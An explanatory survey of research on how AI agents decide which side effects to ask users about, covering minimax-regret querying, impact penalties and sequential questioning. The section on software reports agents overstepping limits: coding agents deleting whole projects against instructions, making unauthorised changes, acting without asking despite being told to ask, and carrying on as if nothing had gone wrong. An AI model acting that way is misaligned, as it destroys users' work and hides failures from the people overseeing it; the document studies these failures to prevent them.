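# Asking people which side effects matter: how AI agents query users and learn from their feedback

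## Why an agent has to ask which side effects matter

An AI agent that carries out a task for someone usually changes more than the task requires. Some of the extra changes are harmless, a few are useful, and others annoy or hurt the person who set the task. The instructions seldom specify which changes matter. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed side effects among the field's open problems, and one line of research since then has studied how an agent can learn which ones matter by asking people.

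*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with a household robot told to switch off a light as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet and leaves it dirty. Two other routes lead through an open doorway, past a box that the robot must push aside, and through a second door that it must open. A fourth route avoids all the boxes, but it is longer and also requires opening the second door. An open door may let the cat out. The boxes may hold something fragile, but only the user knows what is in them.

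A *side effect* is a change the agent makes to its environment that is not part of its assigned task. It is *negative* if the *user*, the person the agent works for and asks, minds it. The dirty carpet is a negative side effect only in a household where somebody cares about the carpet. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." But *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) points out that the same effect can be good for one person and bad for another. In its example of a kitchen shared by several students, an agent that makes a salad and leaves the fridge open completes its task but spoils the next cook's ingredients. Asking the user takes the next cook's interests into account only to the extent that the user cares about them.

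To plan a route, the robot needs a model of the house. The usual choice is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which describes a task as a set of states, the actions open to the agent, the chances of moving from one state to another under each action, and the *rewards*, numbers that score each action in each state. The full definition adds a starting state and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A *feature* is one describable aspect of the environment, such as whether the carpet is clean. A state specifies the value of every feature, so the number of states grows quickly as features are added. One carpet, three doors and a switch, with two values each, give 32 combinations, and the positions of the robot and the boxes add more. A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, and its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following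 it. If the reward is minus one for every move until the light is off, the best policy crosses the carpet, because the reward does not depend on the carpet.

Zhang and colleagues sort the features by what the agent has heard about them. *Free* features are those the agent knows it may change: its own position, and the switch, since the order implies both. *Locked* features are those it knows it must not change, such as a vase the user has told it to leave alone. Everything the user has not mentioned is *unknown*, which here covers the carpet, the boxes and the doors. The user's own view has no such third category. Each feature is in fact either free or locked, and the agent has not learned which. (Real permissions can be fussier. A user might let the robot slide a box a short way, or leave inner doors open so long as the outer door stays shut.)

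The cautious default is to treat every unknown feature as locked. In the example, this rules out all four routes, because each one dirties the carpet or opens the second door. Unless there is an even longer detour, the robot has to ask or leave the light on.

### What instructions leave out

Users don't start by telling the agent every side effect that matters to them, though that would be simpler. Zhang and colleagues explain that users lack the time, patience or foresight to go through every feature, and may wrongly assume that the agent has common sense about cats and vases. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, add a less obvious reason, which is that people forget to state these preferences because they are already satisfied, as when nobody thinks to mention a vase that is standing there unbroken.

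More diligence would not solve the problem either, because a list of what the agent should leave alone would have to cover every aspect of the environment. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) connects this difficulty to the frame problem, a puzzle from 1969 about how to write down everything an action does *not* change.

Some omissions come from the designer, who has no particular user to consult yet. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar give three reasons why an agent doesn't know about its side effects: they are hard to foresee, people use the system in different places from those where it was tested, and preferences vary between people and cultures. Their survey includes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the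 floor. The problem was discovered only after the product reached a region where people sleep on the floor.

Designers routinely correct a reward after seeing it go wrong, but this only works for mistakes that someone can undo. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) describe a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment. Correcting the robot's reward, even promptly, does not repair the equipment. This is the main argument for finding out beforehand which side effects matter.

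How much information the agent needs depends on the side effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by severity, among other things. People can live with a mild one. A severe one, such as a self-driving car failing to recognise a construction worker's hand signals, is a reason to take the system off the road and redesign it. They suspect that many cases fall between these, such as a car driving through puddles at full speed and soaking pedestrians. Questions to users are most useful in that middle range, since it is already clear that the car should obey the construction worker.

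They also separate avoidable side effects from unavoidable ones. If a dry road leads to the destination, the car can take it, and it only needs to know that the user objects to splashing. If every road has puddles, the car must either splash someone or arrive late, and knowing that the user objects is not enough to choose between them. The agent also has to learn how many minutes of delay the user would accept to avoid a splash, which varies from one user to the next.

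### Why a penalty on all change is not enough

One way to spare the user the questions is to make change itself costly. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most such proposals in a single form:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here R_spec is the reward the designer wrote, b is a baseline state (typically the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing), d measures how far the actual state s is from the baseline, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The best-known methods differ in d. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses *relative reachability*, the average drop in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. *Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner and colleagues, uses the change, up or down, in how well the agent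 could do on a set of other reward functions. The *future tasks* method (2020) instead rewards the agent for staying able to complete tasks it might receive later, excluding those that would have become impossible anyway.

These methods can make an agent avoid side effects that nobody has described to it. In the small grid worlds where Turner and colleagues tested theirs, as few as five randomly generated reward functions were enough. A penalty can also discourage unnecessary changes while still allowing those the task needs. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) compare an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette with one that could save a few steps by walking through a vase. With a suitable weight, the penalty is smaller than the reward for the omelette but larger than the benefit of the saved steps.

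But the penalty measures the size of a change, not how much the user minds it. Suppose a house has one carpet and one door, and the robot can open and close the door but cannot clean. There are four states, and the robot can reach all of them at the start. Once the carpet is dirty, the robot can reach only two, so relative reachability (in its simplest version, which ignores the number of steps) gives a penalty of 2/4 = 0.5. Opening the door has no penalty because the robot can close it again. These penalties stay the same even if the user plans to throw the carpet away on Friday and opening the door could let the cat out. Adding the cat's location to the model would help with the cat, but the penalty still wouldn't reflect the user's plans for the carpet.

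Lindner and colleagues make the same point with a chemical plant. The agent maximises production and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. It prefers whichever of two reactions produces less waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and the other reaction gives off harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight λ doesn't fix this, because the agent keeps choosing the toxic reaction until λ is so high that it shuts the plant down.

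Shah and colleagues tested a case where the user welcomes a side effect. In their grid world, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a fresh battery, and the user wants it to keep running. When the robot's stated task was only to stand at a certain door, it did not put the battery in the train under either relative reachability or a plain penalty on changed features, because both methods treated using up a battery as damage. Schimpf and Fluri reviewed relative reachability, attainable utility and future tasks, and concluded that none of them distinguishes beneficial large impacts from harmful ones. They ran no experiments, but the battery test supports their conclusion for relative reachability. A designer could choose the reward functions in Turner's method to reflect what the user values, but that requires writing down the user's values, which was the original problem.

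An agent can infer some of a user's wishes without asking. Shah and colleagues propose an algorithm that treats the state of a room as evidence of what the people living in it have wanted. With this algorithm, the robot kept the train running, but it walked through a vase that stood well away from the resident's usual path. The resident would not have bumped into the vase anyway, so finding it unbroken was no evidence that anyone cared about it. This kind of inference can reduce the number of questions, but the agent still has to ask about side effects in places where it goes and the user does not.

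Penalties are a poor way to judge side effects, but they can still serve as a reasonable warning. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the agent should consult the designer.

### The same gap in software

Research on side effects has moved from robots in grid worlds to language-model agents that work on people's computers. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In one, a user told the agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. A general penalty on change would help little with such a task, because the task is to delete things. The user may want a thousand temporary files removed and still be badly harmed by the loss of one unsaved draft.

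Among the reports with enough detail to judge, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on, and 40% involved losses that nobody could fully recover. In 68%, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. These figures describe the damage in reported incidents but don't measure how often such damage happens, because people rarely post about sessions where nothing goes wrong.

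*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents cause side effects by running eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, through 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a set of changes the user has authorised. Apart from a small allowance for bookkeeping, everything else is locked, in the terms used above, and changing it counts as a side effect. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The 12.8% figure includes deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked and could not miss the goal because the benchmark set none. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs had an unauthorised change. On the ambiguous ones, the agents acted without asking 38.8% of the time, although they had been instructed to ask.

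Agents behave similarly on longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes an agent that noticed it had about 398 MB of free disk space and then downloaded 372 MB of audio. Agents that got stuck tended to force their way past the obstacle instead of asking the user for help.

### The steps of the task

Consulting the user well involves six steps, and a procedure can fail at any of them.

1. **List the possible changes.** In the house these are the features of the model; on a computer they are files, messages, settings and calendar entries. A change that is missing from the list can never become a question.
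2. **Decide which are worth asking about.** Zhang and colleagues reject asking about every unknown feature as "unbearably tedious" for the user. A box that lies on no route the robot would ever choose needs no question. For the rest the agent needs a rule of choice, such as minimax regret, which picks the question whose worst-case shortfall against the best alternative is smallest.
3. **Choose a form of question.** The agent can ask whether a feature is free, request approval for a single action just before taking it (a permission prompt), or invite the user to correct it or show it how. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that some forms demand constant supervision or a good deal of mental effort.
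4. **Learn from the answers.** Permission to dirty one carpet may or may not extend to the carpet next door. Answers can also come late, or be biased.
5. **Plan with what the agent has learned.** It can treat the answers as hard limits or as costs to weigh against the task. If some harm is unavoidable, it also needs to know how much worse a performance the user will accept in order to reduce that harm.
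6. **Check the result in new situations.** The user answered questions about one house, or one project, and the agent will go on to work in others. The check has to cover everything the agent changed, since a light that is off looks the same whichever way the robot went.

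## Choosing one question to improve on a plan already known to be safe

Suppose the house with the light switch also has a long detour that changes nothing. A robot that treats unknown features as locked can then reach the switch without asking anyone, but it takes its time, and the user might have been quite happy for it to cross the carpet. Zhang and colleagues designed their 2018 method for this situation. The agent already has a safe plan and may interrupt the user once. Its question can cover at most k features, and for each one the user replies that it is free or that it is locked. The method picks the k features. (An agent that has no safe plan to start from needs a different procedure.)

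### The best plan that needs no permission

The agent starts from the *safely-optimal policy*, the best policy that changes no locked or unknown feature. Zhang and colleagues count a feature as changed if the policy ever enters a state where the feature's value differs from its starting value, so a robot that opens a door and closes it behind itself has still changed the door.

They find this policy with a linear program, a problem in which a computer maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. Its variables are *occupancy measures*. For each state s and action a, x(s, a) is the number of times the agent can expect to take action a in state s, with later visits discounted. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent follows a fixed route that never returns to the same state, x is 1 for the first step, 0.9 for the second, 0.81 for the third, and 0 for everything off the route. The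 program is:

maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

subject to Σ x(s′, a′) = γ · Σ x(s, a) · T(s′ | s, a) + δ(s′, s₀) for every state s′,

and x(s, a) = 0 for every state s in which a locked or unknown feature has changed.

Here r(s, a) is the reward, T(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and δ(s′, s₀) is 1 if s′ is the starting state and 0 otherwise. The sum on the left of the first constraint runs over the actions a′ available in s′. That constraint ensures that the agent acts in a state only as often as it arrives or starts there. The last constraint makes the plan safe. In the resulting policy, the agent in state s takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, a three-page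 version of the same work, credit this use of linear programming to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs.

Give the robot a reward of −1 for each move, with no discounting, and put one box in its way instead of two. Suppose the routes have these values:

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | carpet | −4 |
| Past the box and through the door | box, door | −6 |
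| Around the box and through the door | door | −8 |
| The detour | none | −10 |

As long as the carpet, the box and the door are all unknown, the linear program returns the detour.

Setting x to exactly zero can rule out low-risk routes when actions have uncertain results. If walking past a vase has a one-in-a-thousand chance of knocking it over, the broken vase has a small positive occupancy, so the program rules out that route just as it rules out one that goes straight through the vase. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, suggest replacing the zero with an upper bound in such cases, which means someone has to decide how much risk to the vase is acceptable.

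### Which features are worth asking about

A question about a feature is useful only if some answer could change what the agent does. To find such features, Zhang and colleagues consider every way the user might divide the unknown features into free and locked ones. They call the best policy that respects a given division, if one exists, a *dominating policy*. An unknown feature is *relevant* if at least one dominating policy changes it. In the example, all four routes are dominating policies, and the carpet, the box and the door are relevant.

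The obvious way to find the dominating policies is to solve the linear program for every set of features the user might lock. The original house has one carpet, three boxes and three doors, which makes 128 sets, and each further unknown feature doubles the number. The algorithm DomPolicies builds up the list of relevant features as it goes, so that it never has to consider most of these sets:

1. Start with an empty list of relevant features.
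2. Take the smallest set of listed features that has not come up yet. At the start this is the empty set.
3. Skip it if the pruning rule below applies.
4. Otherwise, solve the linear program with the features in this set locked and all other unknown features free. Store the resulting policy, and add every unknown feature it changes to the list.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no set of listed features remains.

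To support pruning, each time the algorithm solves the program with a set L locked, it stores L and R, the set of unknown features that the resulting policy changes. It can skip any later set that contains all of L and none of R. Locking more features can only rule out policies, and the best policy under L changes none of the newly locked features, so it is still allowed and still the best.

In the original house, with two boxes in the way and no detour, this lets the algorithm solve only five programs and skip 11 of the 16 sets. With nothing locked, the best policy crosses the carpet. That policy remains available in every set that leaves the carpet free, so the algorithm skips the seven other sets without the carpet. With only the carpet locked, the best route goes past the first box and through the door. Locking the second box as well would not change that route, so the algorithm skips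 that set too. Locking the carpet and the first box gives the route past the second box. Locking the carpet and the door leaves no route, so the algorithm skips the three larger sets that include both. The last program, with the carpet and both boxes locked, gives the route that opens the door and avoids the boxes. The algorithm never adds the third box or the third door to its list.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the best policy for any set of locked features, even though it looks only at features that have already turned up. Suppose the user locks some features that are on the final list and some that are not. The algorithm has already found the best policy for the case where only the first group is locked. That policy changes no unlisted feature, since otherwise the feature would be on the list, so it also satisfies the other locks and is still the best policy.

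How much the pruning rule saves depends on the layout. In two of the paper's examples with n carpets, all of them relevant, the algorithm solves only n + 1 programs. In a third example, it has to solve half of all possible programs.

### Scoring a question by its worst case

The agent has to choose its question before it hears the answer. W(F) is the value of the best policy that changes no locked feature and no unknown feature outside the set F. In the one-box house, W is −10 with no permissions and −8 with permission to open the door. Permission to move only the box leaves W at −10, because the only route past the box also goes through the door, but permission for both raises it to −6. Any set that includes the carpet gives −4.

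Let q be the set of features in the question, and c the set of unknown features that the user in fact regards as free. The agent gains permission for the features in both sets. Its *post-response utility* is the value of the safely-optimal policy once it has heard the answer:

u(q, c) = W(q ∩ c)

A feature the user would have allowed, but which the agent did not ask about, stays locked for planning purposes.

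To compare q with a rival question q′, Zhang and colleagues imagine an adversary who picks the user's permissions to make q look as bad as possible beside q′. The resulting gap is the *pairwise maximum regret*:

PMR(q, q′) = max over c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

If the adversary may also pick the rival question, from all sets of k relevant features, the result is the *maximum regret* of q:

MR(q) = max over q′ of PMR(q, q′)

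The agent asks the question with the smallest maximum regret, called the *minimax-regret query*.

Computing these maxima directly would mean going through every rival question and every pattern of permissions. There is a shortcut, because the adversary never benefits from freeing features that are not part of the rival question. Those permissions could only help the agent. All the adversary has to do is choose one route and make free exactly the features which that route changes. The formula becomes

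MR(q) = max over π′ of [V(π′) − W(q ∩ rel(π′))]

where V(π′) is the value of policy π′, rel(π′) is the set of unknown features it changes, and π′ ranges over the dominating policies that change at most k of them. DomPolicies has already found all of these.

In the table below, each of the three middle columns gives the regret if the user allows exactly what one route needs.

| Features in the question | Carpet route | Box-and-door route | Door-only route | Maximum regret |
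|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpet | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
| door | 6 | – | 0 | 6 |
| box | 6 | – | 2 | 6 |
| carpet, door | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| carpet, box | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| box, door | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

With k = 1, the robot should ask about the carpet. The worst case is then a user who minds the carpet but not the door. The robot takes the detour at −10, while asking about the door would have led to −8, so the regret is 2. If the robot asks about the door instead, the worst case is a user who doesn't mind a dirty carpet, and the regret is 6, the difference between −4 and −10. Asking about the box has the same worst case. The dashes mark a route that needs two permissions, which the robot can't get by asking about one feature.

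With k = 2, the best question covers the carpet and the door. If the user allows the box and the door but not the carpet, the robot goes through the door at −8 and misses the −6 route, a regret of 2. With the same user, asking about the carpet and the box gives a regret of 4, because permission for the box is useless without permission for the door, so the robot takes the detour. Leaving out the carpet risks a regret of 6.

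The smallest maximum regret is 2 whether the robot asks about one feature or two, but asking about a second feature can still help. If the user minds only the carpet, the one-feature robot stays on the detour, while the two-feature robot saves two moves. Maximum regret doesn't reflect this gain because it compares a question only with others of the same size, and a two-feature question is compared with better alternatives. The agent therefore can't use maximum regret to decide whether a second feature is worth the user's time.

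### Why regret, and what it ignores

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) had already applied minimax regret to MDPs in which the user has specified the rewards only roughly. The paper traces the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. It finds that maximin, which picks the option with the best worst-case value, leads to overly conservative policies. Maximin can't help choose a question, because the worst case for every question is a user who refuses everything. The robot then takes the detour whatever it asked about, so every question gets −10. Minimax regret avoids this tie because it penalizes a question only in cases where another question would have done better.

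The other option is to put probabilities on the user's answers and maximise the expected value. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because it gives a guarantee. If a policy has maximum regret δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whatever the true rewards are. They add that regret is often easier to compute. In the one-box house, a robot that asks about the carpet and the door is guaranteed that no other two-feature question would have saved it more than two moves.

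The drawback is that minimax regret ignores how likely the user is to permit each side effect. Suppose the carpet is white and new, and there is only a 5% chance that the user will let the robot walk on it, but a 90% chance that they will let it open the door. Asking only about the carpet saves 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 moves on average, while asking only about the door saves 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, yet the agent would still ask about the carpet under minimax regret. A designer with reasonable estimates of what users permit would do better to use them, and can keep the rest of the method because the dominating policies do not depend on the probabilities.

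### Searching fewer questions

The number of possible questions grows quickly. With 10 relevant features, there are 45 questions about two of them and 210 about four. Zhang and colleagues' search algorithm, MMRQ-k, avoids scoring them all by using two results they prove.

The agent can limit its search to a *sufficient feature set*. A question's adversarial policy is the route that gives the question its maximum regret. A set of at least k features is sufficient if, for every k-feature question drawn from it, the adversarial policy changes no unknown features outside the set. The best question within such a set is also the best overall. In the one-box house with k = 1, the search might start with the carpet. The adversarial policy for the carpet question is the door-only route, so the door joins the set. The adversarial policy for the door question is the carpet route, and the carpet is already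 in the set, so the search can stop without scoring the box.

*Query dominance* lets the algorithm reject a question without scoring it. The door question has a regret of 6 because it includes nothing that would open up the carpet route. The box question doesn't either, so its regret must be at least 6. In general, a new question's maximum regret is at least as large as that of an already scored question q if, among the features that q's adversarial policy changes, the new question covers none that q doesn't already cover.

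MMRQ-k repeatedly scores a question, adds the features of the adversarial policy to its set, forms the new questions that this makes possible, and discards the dominated ones. In one of the paper's layouts, with a row of n carpets and k = 2, it needs to consider only the first three carpets to choose a question, however large n is. In another layout, it has to score every pair.

An alternative that takes less computation is the *Chain of Adversaries*, a greedy heuristic that Zhang and colleagues adapt from Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier's work on recommender systems. It starts with an empty question and looks for the route with the largest regret that still fits within k features. It adds that route's features to the question and repeats until the question is full or stops growing. In the one-box house with k = 2, it adds the carpet and then the door, which is the right choice.

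The heuristic goes wrong if the box-and-door route is worth −3 instead of −6. It then adds the box and the door in its first round, because that route offers the largest gain over the detour, and has no room left for the carpet. Its question has a maximum regret of 6, which occurs if the user would allow only the carpet. Asking about the carpet and the door has a maximum regret of 5. The mistake can be much larger. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' slides, the greedy question has a maximum regret of 10, compared with 1 for the best question.

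### The simulated office

Zhang and colleagues compared these ways of choosing a question on a 6 by 6 grid. The robot starts in the bottom-left corner and has to turn off a switch in the top-right corner, moving north, east or northeast. Each of the 1,500 trials places 10 clean carpets at random, and the robot does not know which of them it may dirty. Crossing a carpet gives a reward of 0, while every other cell gives a random reward between −1 and 0, so the robot generally prefers the carpets. The left column and the top row never contain carpets, so the robot always has at least one safe route before it asks.

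The score is maximum regret, scaled so that the best possible question gets 0 and a question about only irrelevant features or ones the robot already knows about gets 1. The comparison included MMRQ-k, the Chain of Adversaries, a brute-force search over all questions about relevant features, random questions about relevant features, random questions about any unknown features, and asking no question.

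MMRQ-k matched brute force in every case, as expected from the proofs. Brute force became so slow as k grew that its running times appear only for k = 1, 2 and 3. The Chain of Adversaries was faster than MMRQ-k and often found the best features when k was small, but it did worse than MMRQ-k as k increased. When k was close to the number of unknown features, the choice of features hardly mattered, and even random questions scored well.

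The number of relevant features had a similar effect. If there are at most k, the robot should ask about all of them, and any method that identifies the relevant features will do so. If there are slightly more than k, a random choice among them is sometimes the best question. MMRQ-k outperformed the other methods by the most with k = 4 and 10 relevant features, which gives 210 possible questions. A designer whose agent rarely has more than a few relevant features can use the greedy heuristic or ask about all of them.

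No people took part in these experiments, so the results don't show how people respond to the questions. The experiments also measure each method by the quantity that MMRQ-k minimises. Zhang and colleagues partly make up for this with a further test that uses expected regret, in which the user declares an unknown feature free with probability p. When p is very low, asking any question rarely helps. When p is close to 1, the Chain of Adversaries does about as well as MMRQ-k, because its optimistic choice is usually right. MMRQ-k still did better between these extremes. The test doesn't cover cases where some permissions are much more likely than others, as with the white carpet.

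### What the safety guarantee depends on

The linear program guarantees that the agent changes no locked or unknown feature, provided the agent's model is correct and its list of features is complete. Zhang and colleagues assume both. If the list has no entry for scratches on the floor, the program treats scratched and unscratched floors as the same state, and the robot pushes the box as soon as it has permission to move it. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that an agent's representation often covers only the features that matter for its task. The user must also understand the features in the same way as the agent, which Zhang and colleagues state as a separate assumption in their 2020 paper. For example, a user who says the box may be moved could be thinking of a gentle push.

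Errors in the model of how actions work are just as serious. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can squeeze past a box without touching it, a plan that takes that route is safe only in the model. The method also assumes that features keep their values unless the agent changes them. If a child walks across the carpet in muddy shoes while the robot is on its way, the policy has no instructions for the resulting state, because the program had ruled it out.

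Another assumption is that permissions are independent, so the agent learns nothing about one feature from an answer about another. Often this just wastes questions. A user who doesn't mind one box being moved may well feel the same about the others, and the agent could have asked about all of them at once. But the assumption can also be unsafe. Suppose the user is happy to have either the inner or the outer door open, but not both, because the cat could get out. Asked about each door separately, the user may truthfully call each one free, and the agent will then treat opening both as allowed. The agent also assumes every answer is correct, so if the user mistakenly calls a feature free, the agent stops protecting it.

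Even a correct answer tells the agent little. The user can call the carpet free or locked, but cannot say that a dirty carpet is acceptable if it saves ten minutes and unacceptable if it saves one, or that a change would be welcome. If the user in Shah and colleagues' train experiment declared the battery free, the robot could use it but would still have no reason to put it in the train. In *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects*, the abstract of a Cambridge seminar held a few weeks before the paper's conference, Garriga Alonso (2018) similarly objected that the method does not account for all kinds of positive or negative side effects. He considered it reasonably efficient to compute, but noted that it applies only to models with separate, countable states, and thought that the feedback it needs from people probably would not scale well.

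### When exact computation is too slow

In the worst case, DomPolicies solves 2ⁿ linear programs for n relevant features, which is 1,024 programs for 10 features and about a trillion for 40. Each program is also large, with one variable for every pair of state and action. On the 6 by 6 grid, the robot's position and the 10 carpets alone give 36 × 1,024 = 36,864 combinations.

Zhang and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the agent's computation. The agent can ignore policies that would change more than k unknown features, because a single question could not obtain permission for them. If it is certain that all the boxes have the same status, it can treat them as one feature. It can also stop searching for dominating policies early. In their 2020 experiments on a 10 by 10 grid with 40 carpets, they stopped the search after five seconds and chose questions using the policies found by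 then.

Zhang and colleagues argue that such shortcuts do not endanger the user, because DomPolicies and MMRQ-k only choose a question. The agent does not carry out the policies they compute along the way. After the answer, it plans again with every feature locked except those it has permission to change. If the shortcut led to a poor question, the agent falls back on the safe plan it already had, so rough versions of the method, in their words, "just become less likely to help".

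The argument holds for choosing the question but not for the final plan. In a large environment the agent may be unable to solve even one linear program exactly, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the approximate methods for large problems may guarantee neither safety nor optimality. But checking a route is much easier than finding the best one. If each action has only one possible result, the agent can follow the proposed route through its model step by step and reject it if a locked or unknown feature changes. A builder can therefore use approximate methods to choose the question, as long as the agent checks the final plan exactly. This check will not catch a missing feature or a wrong model, because it relies on the same list of features and the same model.

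### Changes the agent undoes afterwards

Under the strict definition of change, a robot that opens a door has changed it even if it closes the door again, which many users would allow. Zhang and colleagues extend the method with *revertible* features, which the agent may change during the task if it restores their initial values by the end. The agent can then ask two questions about a door, whether it is locked and whether it is revertible.

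The extension widened the difference between the two search methods. With room for two questions, the Chain of Adversaries used both on the second door, to find out whether the robot could leave it open. MMRQ-k used one to ask whether the door was locked and the other to ask whether the carpet was. Closing the door takes the robot only one extra step, so permission to leave it open would save little, while an unlocked carpet could save much more.

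More detailed permissions make the search take more computation. The agent may have to consider every relevant combination of feature values, in the worst case as many as there are states. To limit this, it can treat a door as revertible even if the user would sometimes let it stay open. This is safe but less efficient. Whether "revertible" is the right permission depends on what can happen before the agent undoes the change. For example, a cat could escape through a door that is open for ten seconds, even if the agent then closes it.

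### Testing whether agents ask about what matters

Minimax regret can also be used to judge an agent that chooses its questions by another method. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test language models on 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. In each task, the user knows a few facts that are missing from the request and the records. For each fact, a solver finds the plan whose worse result, with or without the fact, is best. The loss in that worse case is the fact's regret. If the regret is zero, one plan is best either way, so the agent doesn't need to ask. Facts that matter have *twins*, which sound just as important but make no difference. In one task, a 10:00 return deadline for vehicle 1 changes the best plan, while its twin, a 10:40 deadline for vehicle 2, has no effect.

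The four models in the test uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins, so their questions only slightly favored facts that could affect the plan. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of the tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. The hidden facts are working conditions rather than side effects, but an agent with a limited number of questions about side effects has to choose what to ask in the same way.

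A procedure that scores features one at a time, assuming the agent has no other permissions, would never ask about the box, because moving it is useless without the door. But once the user has refused the carpet and allowed the door, permission to move the box would save the robot two moves. The benchmark also has facts whose regret depends on what else the agent knows. A 25-minute limit on ride times has a regret of zero for an agent that knows only the records, and 0.141 for one that knows all the other facts. For vehicle 1's return time, the regret falls from 0.353 to 0.007. Tang and colleagues therefore report both figures for each fact.

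## Asking in sequence until a safe plan is found or ruled out

In the original house, without the long detour, the robot knows of no safe plan at the start, because every route dirties the carpet or opens the second door. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, the robot handles this case by asking about one feature at a time, and each answer can change what it asks next. It stops when it has permission for everything that some route would change, or when the user's refusals rule out every route. The aim is to reach one of these outcomes with the fewest questions on average.

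The robot needs the probability that the user regards each unknown feature as free to work out an average. Zhang and colleagues assume the robot has these probabilities and that the features are independent. They also add a constraint to the linear program that makes the robot reach the switch, because otherwise standing still would count as a safe plan.

The method ends with any safe plan, regardless of quality. If the robot gets permission for a slow route, it stops asking, even if one more question might have gotten it permission for a fast one. A designer who wants a better plan can then switch to the method for improving on a known safe plan.

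### Why the order of questions matters

Suppose the user has already refused the carpet, and a wall blocks the way around the boxes. Two routes remain. Both go through the second door, but one requires moving the left box and the other requires moving the right box. There is a 50% chance that the user will allow the robot to open the door, and a 60% chance for each box. (The paper's main example has the same structure and the same numbers.)

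The robot could start with the route that the user is most likely to allow, and ask about whichever of its features is most likely to be free. Each route has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance, so the robot begins with a box, say the left one. If the user allows it, one question about the door settles the matter. If the user refuses, the robot asks about the right box, and it has to ask about the door as well if the answer is yes. That makes 1.6 further questions on average, so the expected total is

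1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 2.24.

Asking about the door first is better. Half the time the user refuses, and the robot can stop because both routes need the door. Otherwise it asks about one box, and 40% of the time it has to ask about the other:

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7.

Sometimes it is better to ask about a box first. Suppose the user is 90% likely to allow the door but only 10% likely to allow each box. Then there is probably no safe plan, and if the user refuses both boxes, the agent can conclude this without asking about the door. Starting with the door takes 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.9) = 2.71 questions on average, while starting with a box takes 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.1) = 2.09.

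Operations researchers call this the sequential testing problem, which also arises when a doctor decides which test to order next. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews the known solutions. Two cases have simple rules if all questions are equally burdensome. If there is only one route, the robot should first ask about the feature the user is most likely to refuse. If there are several routes and each needs a single permission, it should first ask for the permission the user is most likely to give.

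Most layouts mix the two cases. *Evaluation of DNF Formulas* (2013) states that the general problem is NP-hard, even with equal costs, so a fast method that solves every large case exactly is very unlikely to exist. Zhang and colleagues compute the optimum for small cases by working backwards through every possible combination of answers. Each relevant feature is free, locked or still unknown, so 14 features give 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, combinations.

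### Proving that a safe plan exists, or that none does

To prove that no safe plan exists, the robot needs to find a locked feature on every route. Proving that one exists is less obviously a matter of collecting features, and for this Zhang and colleagues borrow a concept from research on linear programs that have no solution. An *irreducible infeasible set* (IIS) is a set of unknown features that meets two conditions:

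- If the user locks every feature in the set and frees all the other unknown features, no safe plan exists.
- If the user then frees any one feature in the set, a safe plan does exist.

In the example, the door is an IIS by itself because locking it blocks both routes. The two boxes together form another IIS. A safe plan exists exactly when the user has freed at least one feature in every IIS, which here means the door and at least one box.

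Finding either proof is a *set-cover* problem, in which the goal is to pick elements until every set in a collection contains at least one of them. For one proof, locked features have to cover the routes, and for the other, free features have to cover the IISs. An ordinary solver can pick any element it wants, but the robot can only choose which feature to ask about. The user's answer determines whether that feature is locked or free, and therefore which proof it helps.

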